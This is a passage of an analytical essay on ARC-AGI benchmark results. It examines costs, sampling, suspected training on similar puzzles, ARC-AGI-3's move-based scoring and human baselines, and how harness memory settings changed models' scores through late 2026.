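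On the semi-private tasks, Land's system scored 18.7 points more than GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model then listed, at 2.5 times the cost. That lead is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the ordinary GPT-5.2, which generated most of Land's candidates, scored only 1.3 points less than the Pro version at an eighth of the price. Compared with GPT-5.2, Land's system added 20 points for about 20 times the cost, or 4.6 points per doubling of cost. This is close to Poetiq's rate, although the two systems choose their answers quite differently.

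### Paying for failed calls

Land's system scored 76.11% on the public tasks at $19.69 per task, and 72.9% on the semi-private ones at $38.99. The procedure was nearly the same for both sets, so the doubled cost needs an explanation.

Land attributes it to unreliable servers. Even in his public run, only 2,216 of 14,106 calls to GPT-5.2 succeeded. The other 84% hit rate limits, timed out or failed on the server, and his software retried them. ARC Prize carried out the semi-private run while OpenAI's service was unstable, and he thinks that run had at least as many failures and included charges for work that was never used. He has no logs from it, so this is an inference.

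A difference in tool access between the runs supports Land. To protect the hidden tasks, ARC Prize used a mode in which OpenAI keeps no data. The mode also disables tools, so for candidates that would have involved writing, running and correcting code, the system had to write the program in one go. Land says this is substantially cheaper, so the semi-private run should have cost less than the public one. But if the system stopped after eight candidates on fewer of the hidden tasks, part of the semi-private run's extra cost was for real computation.

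If Land is right, half or more of the $38.99 was wasted. Without that waste, his system would cost about 1.3 times as much as GPT-5.2 Pro instead of 2.5 times, with no change in how it reasons. Land prefers the cost on the public tasks as a measure of what his system needs. But he tuned the system on those tasks, so pairing the lower cost with the higher score makes it look somewhat better than it is. Each score comes from a single run because repeating one would cost about $2,400.

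### The 390-fold fall

Vahdati and colleagues report a much larger fall in cost on the older ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, o3 scored 87.5% at about $4,500 per task. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, an apparent 390-fold drop. They say the drop seems to come mostly from drawing fewer samples per task rather than from more efficient reasoning.

The size of the fall depends heavily on which runs one compares:

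| From | To | Change in score | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 1,024 samples ($4,560) | GPT-5.2 Pro ($11.64) | 87.5% to 90.5% | 390-fold |
| o3, 6 samples ($26) | GPT-5.2 Pro ($11.64) | 75.7% to 90.5% | 2.2-fold |
| o3, 6 samples ($26) | Gemini 3 Flash ($0.17) | 75.7% to 84.7% | 150-fold |
| o3, 1,024 samples ($4,560) | Gemini 3 Flash ($0.17) | 87.5% to 84.7% | 27,000-fold |

The last row is about as defensible as the first, even though it looks implausible, because 84.7% is within sampling error of 87.5% on 100 tasks. The size of the fall also depends on which of ARC Prize's three estimates for o3 is used as the starting point. The 390-fold fall becomes 300-fold with the December 2024 estimate and 2,900-fold with the March 2025 estimate.

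#### Fewer samples

Vahdati and colleagues are right that the 390-fold fall in cost mostly reflects an extravagant starting point. The first two rows show that cutting o3's samples from 1,024 to 6 reduces its cost by a factor of 175 and lowers its score by 12 points. Moving from the 6-sample run to GPT-5.2 Pro reduces the cost by another factor of 2.2 and raises the score by 15 points.

Treating fewer samples as an alternative to better reasoning goes too far, because a developer can stop paying for a thousand attempts only when the model no longer needs them. o3 couldn't reach 90% with six samples, or even with 1,024. If GPT-5.2 Pro reaches it with only a few, each attempt must be right far more often than o3's were.

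#### Better models and lower prices

The comparison between o3's smaller run and Gemini 3 Flash is more informative because the smaller run used six samples rather than a thousand. Going from six samples to one can account for at most a factor of 6 in the cost reduction, so other changes must account for a factor of at least 25.

Part of the 150-fold fall in cost per task comes from cheaper tokens. ARC Prize priced o3's tokens at about $80 per million. If Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 56,000 tokens per task, as many as o3 wrote in a single attempt, then its cost of $0.17 per task implies a price of about $3 per million, 26 times lower than o3's. On that assumption, cheaper tokens and fewer attempts explain the entire fall in cost, and the improvement in the model is reflected in the score, which rose by 9 points with one attempt instead of six. If Flash wrote fewer tokens, the price per token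 fell by less, and shorter reasoning explains part of the fall in cost.

A lower price per token can have several causes, including a smaller model, better chips and a thinner profit margin. Only some of these reduce the computation. The published costs don't show how much each cause contributed, so a 150-fold fall in cost doesn't establish a 150-fold fall in compute.

### Training on similar puzzles

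A model can also become cheaper to run on ARC tasks because it was trained on similar tasks and so needs less reasoning during the test.

ARC Prize believes that this has happened. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, its staff noticed that the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and also called 6 magenta. ARC stores its grids as digits, and in its colour code 3 is green and 6 is magenta. But the foundation's prompt contained only digits, with no mention of ARC or colours. The model must have learned the code in training and recognised the format.

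This is good evidence that ARC data was in the training material, but it doesn't show how much there was. ARC's public tasks, and many programs that display or solve them, have been on the web for years, so a model could have picked up the colour code without anyone intending it to. *ARC-AGI-3* makes the much stronger claim that the leading models had trained on ARC-like tasks densely enough to reduce the need for adaptation, but the colour code is the only evidence it gives. Elsewhere Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the exposure was deliberate or measure how much it helped. The evidence of deliberate training is firmer for the o3 preview, because OpenAI said it had used 300 of the public tasks.

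Vahdati and colleagues suggest that the leaderboard gains may come mostly from synthetic training puzzles, but they acknowledge that outsiders can't distinguish this from better reasoning because the companies don't disclose their training data.

If the claim is right, a high score is weaker evidence that a model can handle novelty. The model still has to work out each hidden task's rule, but the rule may be new only in how it combines familiar elements. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that future hidden tasks should differ in kind from the published ones.

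### Gains on unpublished tasks

The main reply to this worry is that the scores in the record come from tasks ARC Prize never published, so a model can't have read their solutions on GitHub. Land's two runs also weigh against memorised answers. If his models had known the solutions to the public tasks, they should have scored far higher on those than on the semi-private tasks, but the gap was only three points, which is within sampling error. His system also scored 94.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which he hadn't used when designing it.

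The small gap between public and hidden scores is convincing evidence that models didn't simply recall answers, but much weaker evidence that they were unfamiliar with this kind of puzzle. The public and hidden tasks were designed to be alike, so practice on thousands of similar puzzles would raise both scores and keep the gap small. Some of the hidden tasks may also have leaked during earlier testing.

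Other evidence suggests that practice doesn't fully explain the scores. Moghe and Chin's model had the same exposure to ARC in every version of their experiment, and that exposure alone accounted for no more than 15.5%. The other 52 points came from how they organised the model's work, although familiarity may have made that work easier. ARC Prize also cites AI systems' 2025 results in mathematics and programming, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Training on coloured grids would hardly explain those results. The models probably became better at reasoning and more familiar with ARC at the same time, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

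### Expensive scores as forecasts

The expensive results predicted later scores on the same test very well. Cheaper systems matched o3's 87.5% within a year, though Ord had expected this to take five, and they matched Poetiq's and Land's results within a few months.

The cheaper systems did not reach their scores by running the same procedure at a lower price. Land wrote that the lead of any fixed combination of models would shrink as single models improved, and that it had already begun to shrink after he submitted his system in December 2025. However, ARC Prize predicted that companies would build refinement into their own systems, where customers pay for it without seeing it. A single commercial model may therefore be running something like Poetiq's loop internally, in which case its low price would reflect a better implementation as well as a better model.

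These cases are also similar to one another, which limits how far one can generalise from them. They all come from one series of puzzles, during a period when models were improving quickly and four leading companies were reporting ARC scores in their own publications. Developers had public tasks to practise on and an exact check for every answer. Chollet and colleagues say that current methods can reliably automate a task given these same two conditions, knowledge of the domain and a way to verify answers. Where either is missing, the cost of an expensive success might take much longer to fall.

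Within months of the o3 preview, the released o3 scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder test of the same type. A forecast based on the preview's scores that models would soon handle new grid puzzles in general would have been wrong.

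## ARC-AGI-3 and the limit on actions

A system working on an ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle can check thousands of rules against the examples before it uses one of its two guesses. ARC-AGI-3 limits this kind of checking, because a player learns about a game only by making moves and gets a low score for making many more moves than people do.

### How the games work

On each turn the player sees a grid in up to 16 colours, sometimes after a short animation, and makes one move. Depending on the game, a move is one of five keys, an undo, or a click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, commercial models are told little more in their prompt than that they are playing a game and should win. Like human testers, they also learn which moves are available.

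The designers left letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and the later ones combine what the player has learned with something new. To exclude games that luck could solve, ARC Prize ran programs that played up to a million random moves, and accepted a game only if they finished no level after the first.

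About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

### A walk through ls20

In the public game ls20, as ARC Prize describes it, the player carries a symbol across a map to a matching object and has to transform the symbol on the way. In Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, the symbol is a key and the object is an exit door. The player moves with four arrow keys and has to discover the following:

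1. In level 1, a certain object on the map changes the key's shape, and the door opens only for the right shape. A bar shows how many moves are left, and the level restarts when they run out.
2. In level 2, pellets on the map refill the bar.
3. In level 3, the key also has a colour, which has to be right too.
4. In the last level of an early version, the player could see only part of the map.

A person can learn the controls by pressing each arrow once. The goal is harder to find because the only feedback is the end of the level. A player who happens to cross the transforming object and sees the key change can guess that the key should match something, but one who misses the connection may wander until the moves run out. Six of the 13 people who tried the current version finished all seven levels.

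### Search with plenty of moves

ARC Prize held a preview competition in summer 2025 with much looser limits, allowing each entry up to 96,000 moves per game. It ranked entries by levels finished and used the number of moves only to break ties.

Rudakov and colleagues used this allowance for a systematic search that needed no training. Their program maps each distinct screen and where each move leads, then goes to the nearest screen with an untried move. In games that involve clicking, it first tries shapes that look like buttons.

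In eight-hour runs, the search program finished a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six games. With 4,000 moves per game it finished 19, and a program that moved at random finished 9. An entry built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 finished five levels of the three hidden games, one fewer than the random program. The search program came third in the competition, although a bug limited it to 12 hidden levels.

This program never builds a model of the goal. It did badly on ls20 from level 3 onward because there were too many possible screens to explore. A count of finished levels still gives it full credit for the 30 it finished, but the scoring rule that ARC Prize adopted for the released benchmark would give it almost none. For example, if a person needs 10 moves to finish a level and the program needs 1,000, the program scores 0.01% on that level.

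### The scoring rule

For each level $l$ that the agent finishes, ARC Prize divides the human number of moves, $h_l$, by the agent's number, $a_l$, and squares the result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets a cap of 1.15, which was 1 at launch:

$$S_l=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game is the average over its levels, weighted by level number:

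$$E=\frac{\sum_l l\,S_l}{\sum_l l}$$

In a game with six levels, the first counts for 1/21 of the game's score and the last for 6/21. Credit above 1 on one level can make up for a weak result on another, but not for an unfinished level. An agent that finishes only the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however well it plays them. The total score is the unweighted average over all games.

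The table shows the result for a level that takes a person 10 moves.

| Agent's moves | Score if credit were proportional | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 50 | 20% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |

Because a full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has made five times the human number of moves on a level. In this example the limit is 50 moves, so the last row could not occur in an official run. The cutoff has little effect on that level's score, since finishing later would have earned less than 4%. On the last of six levels, which has the most weight, the agent would lose under 1.2 points of the game's score. The cutoff could lower the score more for an agent that is slow to understand a game but would then have played the later levels well, because it never reaches them.

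### Which people set the baseline

At launch, the human baseline was the second-lowest action count among first-time players. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the current rule dates from 14 April, when the baseline became the median count and the cap on each level's score rose from 1 to 1.15. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest route before the player had any way of knowing, so a tight baseline penalized bad luck. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but fell short on one still scored below 100% overall, because no level could score above 1.

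The median covers only the people who finished the level. If the number of finishers is even, it is the slower of the middle two. If ten people finish, the baseline moves from second place to sixth. If only two or three finish, it stays at second place. The change therefore helps most on easy levels, which tend to have the least weight. ARC Prize put the net effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems.

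The slogan "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) means that at least two people finished each game. In the foundation's data on the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%), so a typical member of the public would score below 100%.

### Scarce moves and free thinking

A player can learn something new about the game only by making a move, so limiting moves brings the test closer to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which rates a system lower the more experience it needs. An agent can still check a theory against everything it has already seen without using a move, but it has to make a move to test a new prediction.

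Action counts are an imperfect measure of exploration because they also include moves that merely carry out a plan. Suppose a level takes 40 moves for someone who already knows the rules. A person explores for 10 moves first and an agent for 30, for totals of 50 and 70. The agent scores 51%, although it needed three times as much exploration. On a level with a short solution, the same difference would lower its score far more.

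The rule also doesn't count thinking, which is reflected only in the cost that ARC Prize reports beside the score. ARC Prize does limit spending to some extent. Its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and exceeded the $10,000 testing limit on the 55 semi-private games, or over $180 per game. The foundation then announced a maximum cost per game. That maximum can't be very tight, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's later run cost $26,000.

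With this much room to think, an agent can simulate the game instead of exploring it. After a few moves, it can write a program that imitates the game, try thousands of move sequences in that program, and play only the best one. Once an agent knows the walls, the transforming object and the door in ls20, it can find the shortest route with a routine search that uses no moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists DreamTeam, a system in which six agents build and revise such a program as they play. Its developers report a score of 38.1% on the public games at a cost of $18,000.

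Simulation is brute force in one sense, but unlike Greenblatt's search over programs, it is limited by what the agent has inferred so far. If the agent has never seen the key change shape, running its simulation a million times won't show that the real key can. The agent could imagine many possible sets of rules and choose the move that best tells them apart, but choosing informative experiments is much of what the benchmark tests. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system learned from few observations, but no evidence that it used little computation.

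### The launch scores

All four commercial models that ARC Prize tested for the launch in March 2026 scored below 1% on the semi-private games.

| Model | Launch score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% |

Critics objected that such scores hide what the models could do. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *ARC-AGI-3* quoted the X user scaling01, who complained that the score doesn't show how many levels a model finished. The forum user momom2 said the metric was close to a binary test of whether a system matches the best human.

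The first complaint is right. Suppose every game has six levels. An agent that finishes only the first level of every game, taking three times as many moves as a human, scores 0.53%. An agent that finishes the first level of one game in nine in as many moves as a human, and finishes nothing else, gets the same score, even though the first agent has learned something about every game and the second has learned nothing about most of them. Both scores are this low largely because of the level weights, since even a perfect first level counts for under 5% of a six-level game's score.

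But a model with a low score can't have finished many of the later levels. With the cutoff, any finished level earns at least 4%, so a model with a total of 0.5% has finished levels that make up at most an eighth of the total weight.

The metric gives partial credit to agents that use more moves than the baseline, so calling it nearly binary is an overstatement. An agent that uses 20% more moves scores 69%, and one that uses 50% more scores 44%. The baseline has also been easier to match since April, because it now comes from the median finisher instead of one of the best.

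ARC Prize squares the ratio of human moves to agent moves because proportional credit would give half marks to an agent that needs twice as many moves as a person. The foundation thinks this would make nearly human play harder to distinguish from clearly wasteful play. Squaring is sensible for a test of efficiency, but it matters mainly for agents that finish most levels, which no model did at launch. Reporting the share of finished levels beside each score would address most of the objection to squaring without changing the formula.

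### What 160 replays showed

Replays show some of what the score leaves out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records from two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. The replays came from the public games. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

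In the most common failure, a model noticed what a move did but never worked out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its fourth move, Opus had identified the key that turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. In this case, prior knowledge made the model less efficient because it wasted moves testing that idea.

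The score can also overstate competence, because an agent gets credit for finishing a level even if it misunderstood how the level worked. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets. It scored 2.04% for the game, in which the first of seven levels is worth at most 3.6%.

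The two models failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory early and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and sometimes named the right one, but didn't commit to it. In ar25, for instance, it identified the mirrored movements but then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

This comparison needs some caution. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize prompted it in a separate mode to explain itself more, which may have changed how it played. ARC Prize also doesn't say how often each failure occurred. But the examples suggest that the models often had the observations they needed and drew the wrong conclusions, which more moves would not necessarily fix.

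### Claude Opus 5

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the semi-private games, about 80 times the best score when the benchmark launched. It also finished five public games that no model had finished before. ARC Prize attributes these results to strong logical reasoning. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Opus 5 translated tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflection by itself, which testers had not seen a model do before.

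An agent could score 30% by finishing every level with 1.8 times the human number of moves, or roughly 30% by matching the human number of moves on the first three levels of every six-level game and then getting stuck. Opus 5 was probably closer to the second case, since models had finished only six of the 25 public games by then. Either way, it must have finished at least 30% of the semi-private levels by weight. A search that tries everything couldn't do this within the cutoff, so the result is much stronger evidence of adaptation than the same score would be on a test that allows unlimited attempts.

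ARC Prize had little time for testing and ran Opus 5 only at its High effort setting, so it is unknown how much the result depended on computation or whether more thinking would have reduced the number of moves. Scores also depend on the software around a model. Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a large gain from changing how the company's own model kept its memory.

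## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra under different harnesses

A harness is the software around a model. In ARC-AGI-3, it sends the model each screen, receives a move, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's harness. In July 2026, OpenAI blamed much of the low score on the harness, which kept erasing what the model had worked out.

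### What Sol could not remember

The harness asks for one move at a time. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, a structured reply must contain exactly one action, so a game of 200 moves takes at least 200 separate requests. Sol reasons privately before each reply. OpenAI found that the harness removed two things between requests:

1. **Private reasoning.** The harness discarded it after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them.
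2. **Old moves.** Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A screen has 4,096 cells, so Sol could see at most about 42 screens.

Suppose that on move 12 of ls20, Sol crosses the object that changes the key's shape and concludes that the key has to match the door. By move 13 it can no longer see that reasoning, so unless it wrote the conclusion in its notes, it has to work it out again from the screens. By about move 54 it can no longer see the screens that showed the key changing shape either, so it has only its notes.

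OpenAI's staff saw this kind of trouble in Sol's games. The model thought for a long time before each move and made little progress.

### Retained reasoning and compaction

OpenAI replaced the harness with one that uses two settings from its own products. With retained reasoning, the model's private reasoning stays in the conversation, so on move 13 Sol would still have its conclusion about the key. With compaction, when the history gets too long, a summary replaces it and the model continues from the summary. OpenAI trains its models to work this way.

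On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. With retained reasoning, Sol thought less before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. The 38.3% reflects both settings, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But the Opus score comes from the semi-private games, which were harder for Sol. With ARC Prize's harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the two settings raised both scores by the same factor, Sol would get about 22% on the semi-private games. The Hacker News commenter intenex quotes an OpenAI estimate of about 30%, which also wouldn't put Sol ahead of Opus 5.

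### Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published the model's results with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features a model's maker designed for it, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested both harnesses on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

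| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

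At every level of effort, the adapter gave a higher score for less money. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

Most of the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% probably came from better handling of the game's history, because with Astra's private reasoning switched off, there should have been little of it for the adapter to retain. Astra could presumably still reason in the text it wrote, and this was the most expensive of the adapter runs.

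ARC Prize doesn't explain why low effort did so much worse than none on the standard harness. One guess is that without private reasoning, Astra put its reasoning in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that reasoning would have been private and lost after each move. Since each score comes from a single run, chance may also explain part of the gap, as well as the small differences among the adapter scores. The twelve runs cost about $358,000 in total, so repeating them would be expensive.

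### Why the better scores cost less

Astra scored 38.6% in a run that cost $48,090 and 99.9% in one that cost $18,817, so a higher cost doesn't necessarily mean a more thorough search. For o3, cost did rise with the amount of sampling, and the run with 171 times as many samples cost about 171 times as much.

Some of the difference comes from repeated thinking. ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. This shows that better memory saves computation even when both runs succeed.

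Failure also costs money, because a stuck agent keeps playing until it reaches the cutoff of five times the human number of moves. In a game with six levels that each take a person 40 moves, an agent that needs 20 moves per level finishes in 120. Another agent that plays the first two levels equally well but gets stuck on the third makes 40 moves and then another 200 before the cutoff. Its total of 240 is twice as many moves, for a seventh of the credit.

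The model rereads the history with each extra move. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a price of $10 per million input tokens, so reading a full window of 175,000 tokens would cost $1.75 per move, before any discount for text the model has already processed. A long game of confused moves is therefore expensive even if the model does little reasoning. This may be why the runs with no reasoning effort cost the most with both harnesses.

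More reasoning can even lower costs. With the adapter, each increase in reasoning effort reduced the total cost, presumably because Astra needed fewer moves or wrote shorter replies. On the standard harness, going from medium to max effort nearly halved the cost and raised the score by 24 points. A model's cost on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore be high because it searched more, or because it failed to retain what it had learned or never worked out how the game worked.

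Even the cheaper runs cost much more than human players. The $18,817 run cost $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they finished.

### Fewer moves than people

The number of moves is better evidence of adaptation than the cost. In the run at max effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Buntz (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the 96% covers only levels that Astra completed, but this leaves out very little, since the run scored 98.6%. Astra beat both the typical tester and the typical player who finished a level.

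ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game. It still thinks this is true of brute-force systems, but now thinks the leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

Astra used about half as many moves as people, which makes blind trial and error an unlikely explanation for its score but doesn't show that it learned twice as fast. A person might explore for 10 moves and then take 40 to carry out a plan that could be done in 15. An agent that explored for the same 10 moves and then played perfectly would need only 25 in total, half as many as the person, without learning any faster. The count does show that Astra's exploration was limited, because the total includes the moves it spent exploring.

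Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. In the game s5i5, it wrote down the lengths of coloured mechanisms and the positions of the buttons that control them, then planned a sequence of extensions and retractions in a shorthand it had invented. In wa30, it recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and what the player was carrying. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise and compact.

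Together with the low move counts, these notes are good evidence that Astra had worked out rules that predicted the effects of its moves. But a neat note can still be wrong, and ARC Prize picked these examples, so they may not be typical.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for the patrols' movements. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats this as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not run code.

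None of this evidence shows how new the games were to Astra. ARC Prize had published the format and 25 games more than five months before Astra's launch, so OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games. That training could have made both its moves and its notes more efficient.

### Memory settings and harnesses built for the test

Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI says it didn't design them for the test. If a developer instead builds a harness around particular games, with instructions or tools based on what they learned from playing them, a high score partly measures the developer's work.

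*ARC-AGI-3* reports a test of such a harness from Duke University. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, a game the harness wasn't tailored to, the model scored 0% with and without it. The Decoder concludes that the model could perceive the games well enough and that custom strategies don't transfer to new games.

The first conclusion is well supported for tr87, since Opus could hardly have scored 97.1% if it had misread the screens. The second needs more evidence, because bp35 might have been too hard for Opus 4.6 even with a harness designed with knowledge of the game. A fair test of transfer would use many familiar and unfamiliar games of similar difficulty. ARC Prize's community leaderboard also lists what appears to be the same harness at 50.2% on the public games, so it may have helped on more than a few of them.

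By July 2026 several developers on that leaderboard had reported nearly perfect scores on the public games:

| System | Score | Total cost | How it plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | 100.0% | $2,986 | Can have a second agent build a program that imitates the game, then plans with it |
| Retrodict | 99.9% | $654 | Tests each proposed rule on the recorded screens before making more moves |
| baseline1 | 99.0% | $400 | Writes a Python program that imitates the game, checks it and plans with it |

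The cheapest of these cost $16 per game. Spending more didn't reliably help. The three entries that cost over $4,000 scored 63.1%, 38.1% and 12.3%. All three methods in the table rely heavily on old observations, which is a sensible way to save moves, and none of them obviously depends on the rules of a particular game. But the scores are self-reported, and the developers could keep improving their systems on the same 25 games. The results show that the right software can solve these games at low cost, but not how the same systems would score on hidden games.

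A harness can also carry knowledge from one attempt to the next. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5.6 that finished all 183 public levels using notes from earlier play, and an official scorecard confirms the result. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored 37.33% without such notes and wrote 195,000 output tokens per game. With the notes from GPT-5.6, it scored 96.42% and wrote 65,000, according to Agno, the software company that ran the experiment.

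This is a useful way to improve a small model at a repeated job, but the games are no longer new to a model that has a manual for them. A scorecard counts only the moves in the attempt it records, so it leaves out the exploration that produced the manual. Retained reasoning and compaction, as OpenAI describes them, preserve only what the model has learned in its current conversation.

### Which settings are fair

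OpenAI argues that a benchmark never measures a model alone, because someone has to choose the model's memory settings, prompt and software. It wants testers to use the same settings as its customers. ARC Prize chose a minimal harness to make models' weaknesses easier to see and to test all companies' models under the same conditions.

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case in his reply, The Decoder reported. He ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are available to every API user and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, which would allow retained reasoning and compaction. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and costs.

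Chollet's rule is reasonable and has support in ARC Prize's testing policy, where the foundation says it tries to give people and AI systems the same test. The human players could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning gives it a harder test. A drawback of the adapter is that ARC Prize can't see the private reasoning it preserves, whereas it can inspect the notes in the standard harness.

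When Astra launched, OpenAI published a table that put Astra's 99.9% with the adapter beside Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness, and mentioned Astra's different harness only in a footnote. TNW repeated the comparison in its launch coverage but later called 62.7% against 7.8% the like-for-like one. If OpenAI's estimate of about 30% for Sol with the new settings is right, Astra leads 99.9% to about 30% when both models use them. Astra is far ahead in both of these comparisons, but by less than in OpenAI's table.

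ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately. It still believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness. Astra's best score with that harness was 62.7%.

ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, despite its score of 99.9%. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove this. Many real tasks lack the fixed rules and definite goals of the benchmark's games. ARC Prize describes Astra as meaningful progress towards generalization, and Knoop said the evidence for AGI was still lacking.

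### Scores after September

Four more models soon came close to a perfect score or reached one. ARC Prize's list of results gives these figures for October and November 2026:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The list gives no harness or cost beside these scores. Changing the harness moved Astra's score by 37 points, so differences of one or two points are a poor basis for ranking the four models. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were finding faults in GPT-6.2 Astra despite its perfect score.

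Other models on the list scored very low on ARC-AGI-3, including some that did well on the older grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. This fits ARC Prize's observation that models tend either to understand the games or to fail at them. But the harness could explain part of the gap between the weaker models and the leading ones, if the weaker models played without the memory features the leading ones had.

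Costs will also be hard to compare over time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Astra's token prices by 20% with the new version.

ARC Prize hasn't applied its spending limit consistently. According to a note on its leaderboard, it shows only systems below the $10,000 limit for semi-private runs, and in 2025 ARC Prize removed o3's most expensive run from the leaderboard's chart under the same limit. All twelve of Astra's runs exceeded the limit, at $17,332 to $49,791, but ARC Prize published them as official results and announced that it would put scores from both harnesses on the leaderboard. Its policy describes the two harnesses and links to Astra's results, but makes no exception for their cost. If ARC Prize had stopped Astra at $10,000, even the cheapest run would have ended with over 40% of its eventual cost unspent.

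## Tests of whether a rule or skill was learned

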